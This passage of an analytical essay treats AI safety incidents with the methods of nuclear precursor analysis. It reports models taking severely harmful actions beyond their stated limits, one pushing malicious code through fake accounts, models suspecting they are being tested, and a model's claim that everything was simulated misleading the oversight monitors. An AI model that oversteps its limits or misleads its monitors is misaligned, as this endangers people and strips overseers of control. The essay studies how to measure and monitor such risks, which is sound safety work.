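The two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack to be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it saw practical difficulties. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier.

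Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

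OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real, so its 32% figure could be too high. But Mythos 5 had also said that real people were simulated, so a model's statement that nothing is real is a poor reason to ignore what it does.

The measured rate of harmful actions depends heavily on the test. In a simulation based on one of its own incidents, Anthropic gave models an exercise they could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI's figures for the newer models were 1% and 0.3%. The two tests measured somewhat different actions, but the newer models were safer than Mythos 5 in both. As with reactors, the comparison is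 more dependable than the absolute rate.

### Whether anyone changed a number

Nobody appears to have published a new probability of AI catastrophe because of the AISI incident. AISI measured how often models attack in its exercises, and estimating the chance of a global disaster from that would require many more assumptions. The closest Anthropic came was to say that its own four incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures could be. Readers can't work out a likelihood ratio from that statement, or from the change in wording from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report.

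Kapoor and Narayanan changed their policy advice after the hacking by OpenAI agents, but did not give a probability. No survey seems to have asked the same experts for their estimates before and after an incident, so there is little evidence on how much incidents change expert opinion.

A small change might have been correct, because people who already expected capable models to break rules under pressure learned little from the incident. Those who had trusted safety training to prevent it should have changed their estimates more. But after an incident, people can easily decide that they had expected it. Forecasters could avoid this by writing down beforehand how likely various incidents would be if the risk were high and if it were low.

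The Forecasting Research Institute's group of 22 sceptics and worried specialists looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of existential risk the most.

### Incidents without a denominator

The AI Incident Database and similar public collections gather reports of harm involving AI, many of them from the news. They are useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had listed, but they don't record how much people use the systems involved. If reported incidents double while use grows fourfold, the rate of reported incidents per use has halved. If reporters have also become twice as likely to notice an incident, the actual rate has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

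Reactor analysts express accident rates per reactor-year, but AI has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can change the rate enormously. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run per 23,500 records. It later searched roughly 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. By then it knew of four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run per 69 million records. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, even though the number of known incidents had risen. Neither rate measures how often a model attacks when it has an open connection and a task it can't otherwise finish.

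The first search had also missed a set of records in which the models had internet access. Companies find more incidents when they look harder, so a short list may mean that a company is safe or that it didn't search well. Outside testers can help only if they have access to the models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI later included the model in its 100 exercises.

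Companies and testers also change their systems after an incident. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests. Anthropic set out its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and has since tightened its monitoring and the security of its test environments. These changes are sensible, but they mean that the rate of nine runs in 43 applies to a setup that no longer exists. Reactor analysts had the same problem after Three Mile Island, although their plants stayed in service for decades, while Mythos 5 had a successor within months.

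### Scoring AI precursors

Somebody would have to define the accident that AI incidents could lead to before scoring them the way the NRC scores reactor precursors. California's legal threshold for catastrophic harm would be a much easier definition to use than human extinction.

Analysts would then need an event tree showing what still stood between the incident and that accident. Suppose a model has submitted malicious code to a software project. To cause serious harm, the code must get past the project's maintainer (a chance of 1 in 10), a monitor must fail to stop the model (1 in 5), and the code must spread widely before anyone removes it (1 in 10). These invented figures give a score of

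0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Nine such incidents in 43 runs would imply one serious accident in about 2,400 runs. That rate would apply only to runs under the same conditions.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's failures are independent of the model's mistakes, which may be wrong. When Anthropic replayed its own Mythos 5 incident to monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, the monitors missed it because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. If the same bad reasoning causes the attack and causes the monitor to miss it, which is known as a common-cause failure, the middle figure is close to 1 and the score rises to about 1 in 100.

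Anthropic's tests also show that analysts could measure some of these figures. The company's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The filters on its general-release model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and another set would have blocked two. A scoring programme could repeat such tests after every incident and publish the results by model and version, but evaluators would need incidents and hidden tests that the models had not learned to recognise.

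It would also need fixed rules for what counts as a precursor, reports of near misses as well as harm, and figures for how much each system is used. Companies have reasons to score their own incidents leniently, so an outside body should score them. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to records from outside the period in which they happened, is a start. Jackson and colleagues also call for institutions that can maintain and update AI risk models, as the NRC has done with its precursor programme since 1979.

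The scores would be most reliable for accidents only a few steps away from the incidents, such as a large cyberattack. To extend the tree to a permanent loss of human control, analysts would have to estimate how an AI system that had broken into one network might gain lasting power over governments and armies, and no incident so far has tested those steps.
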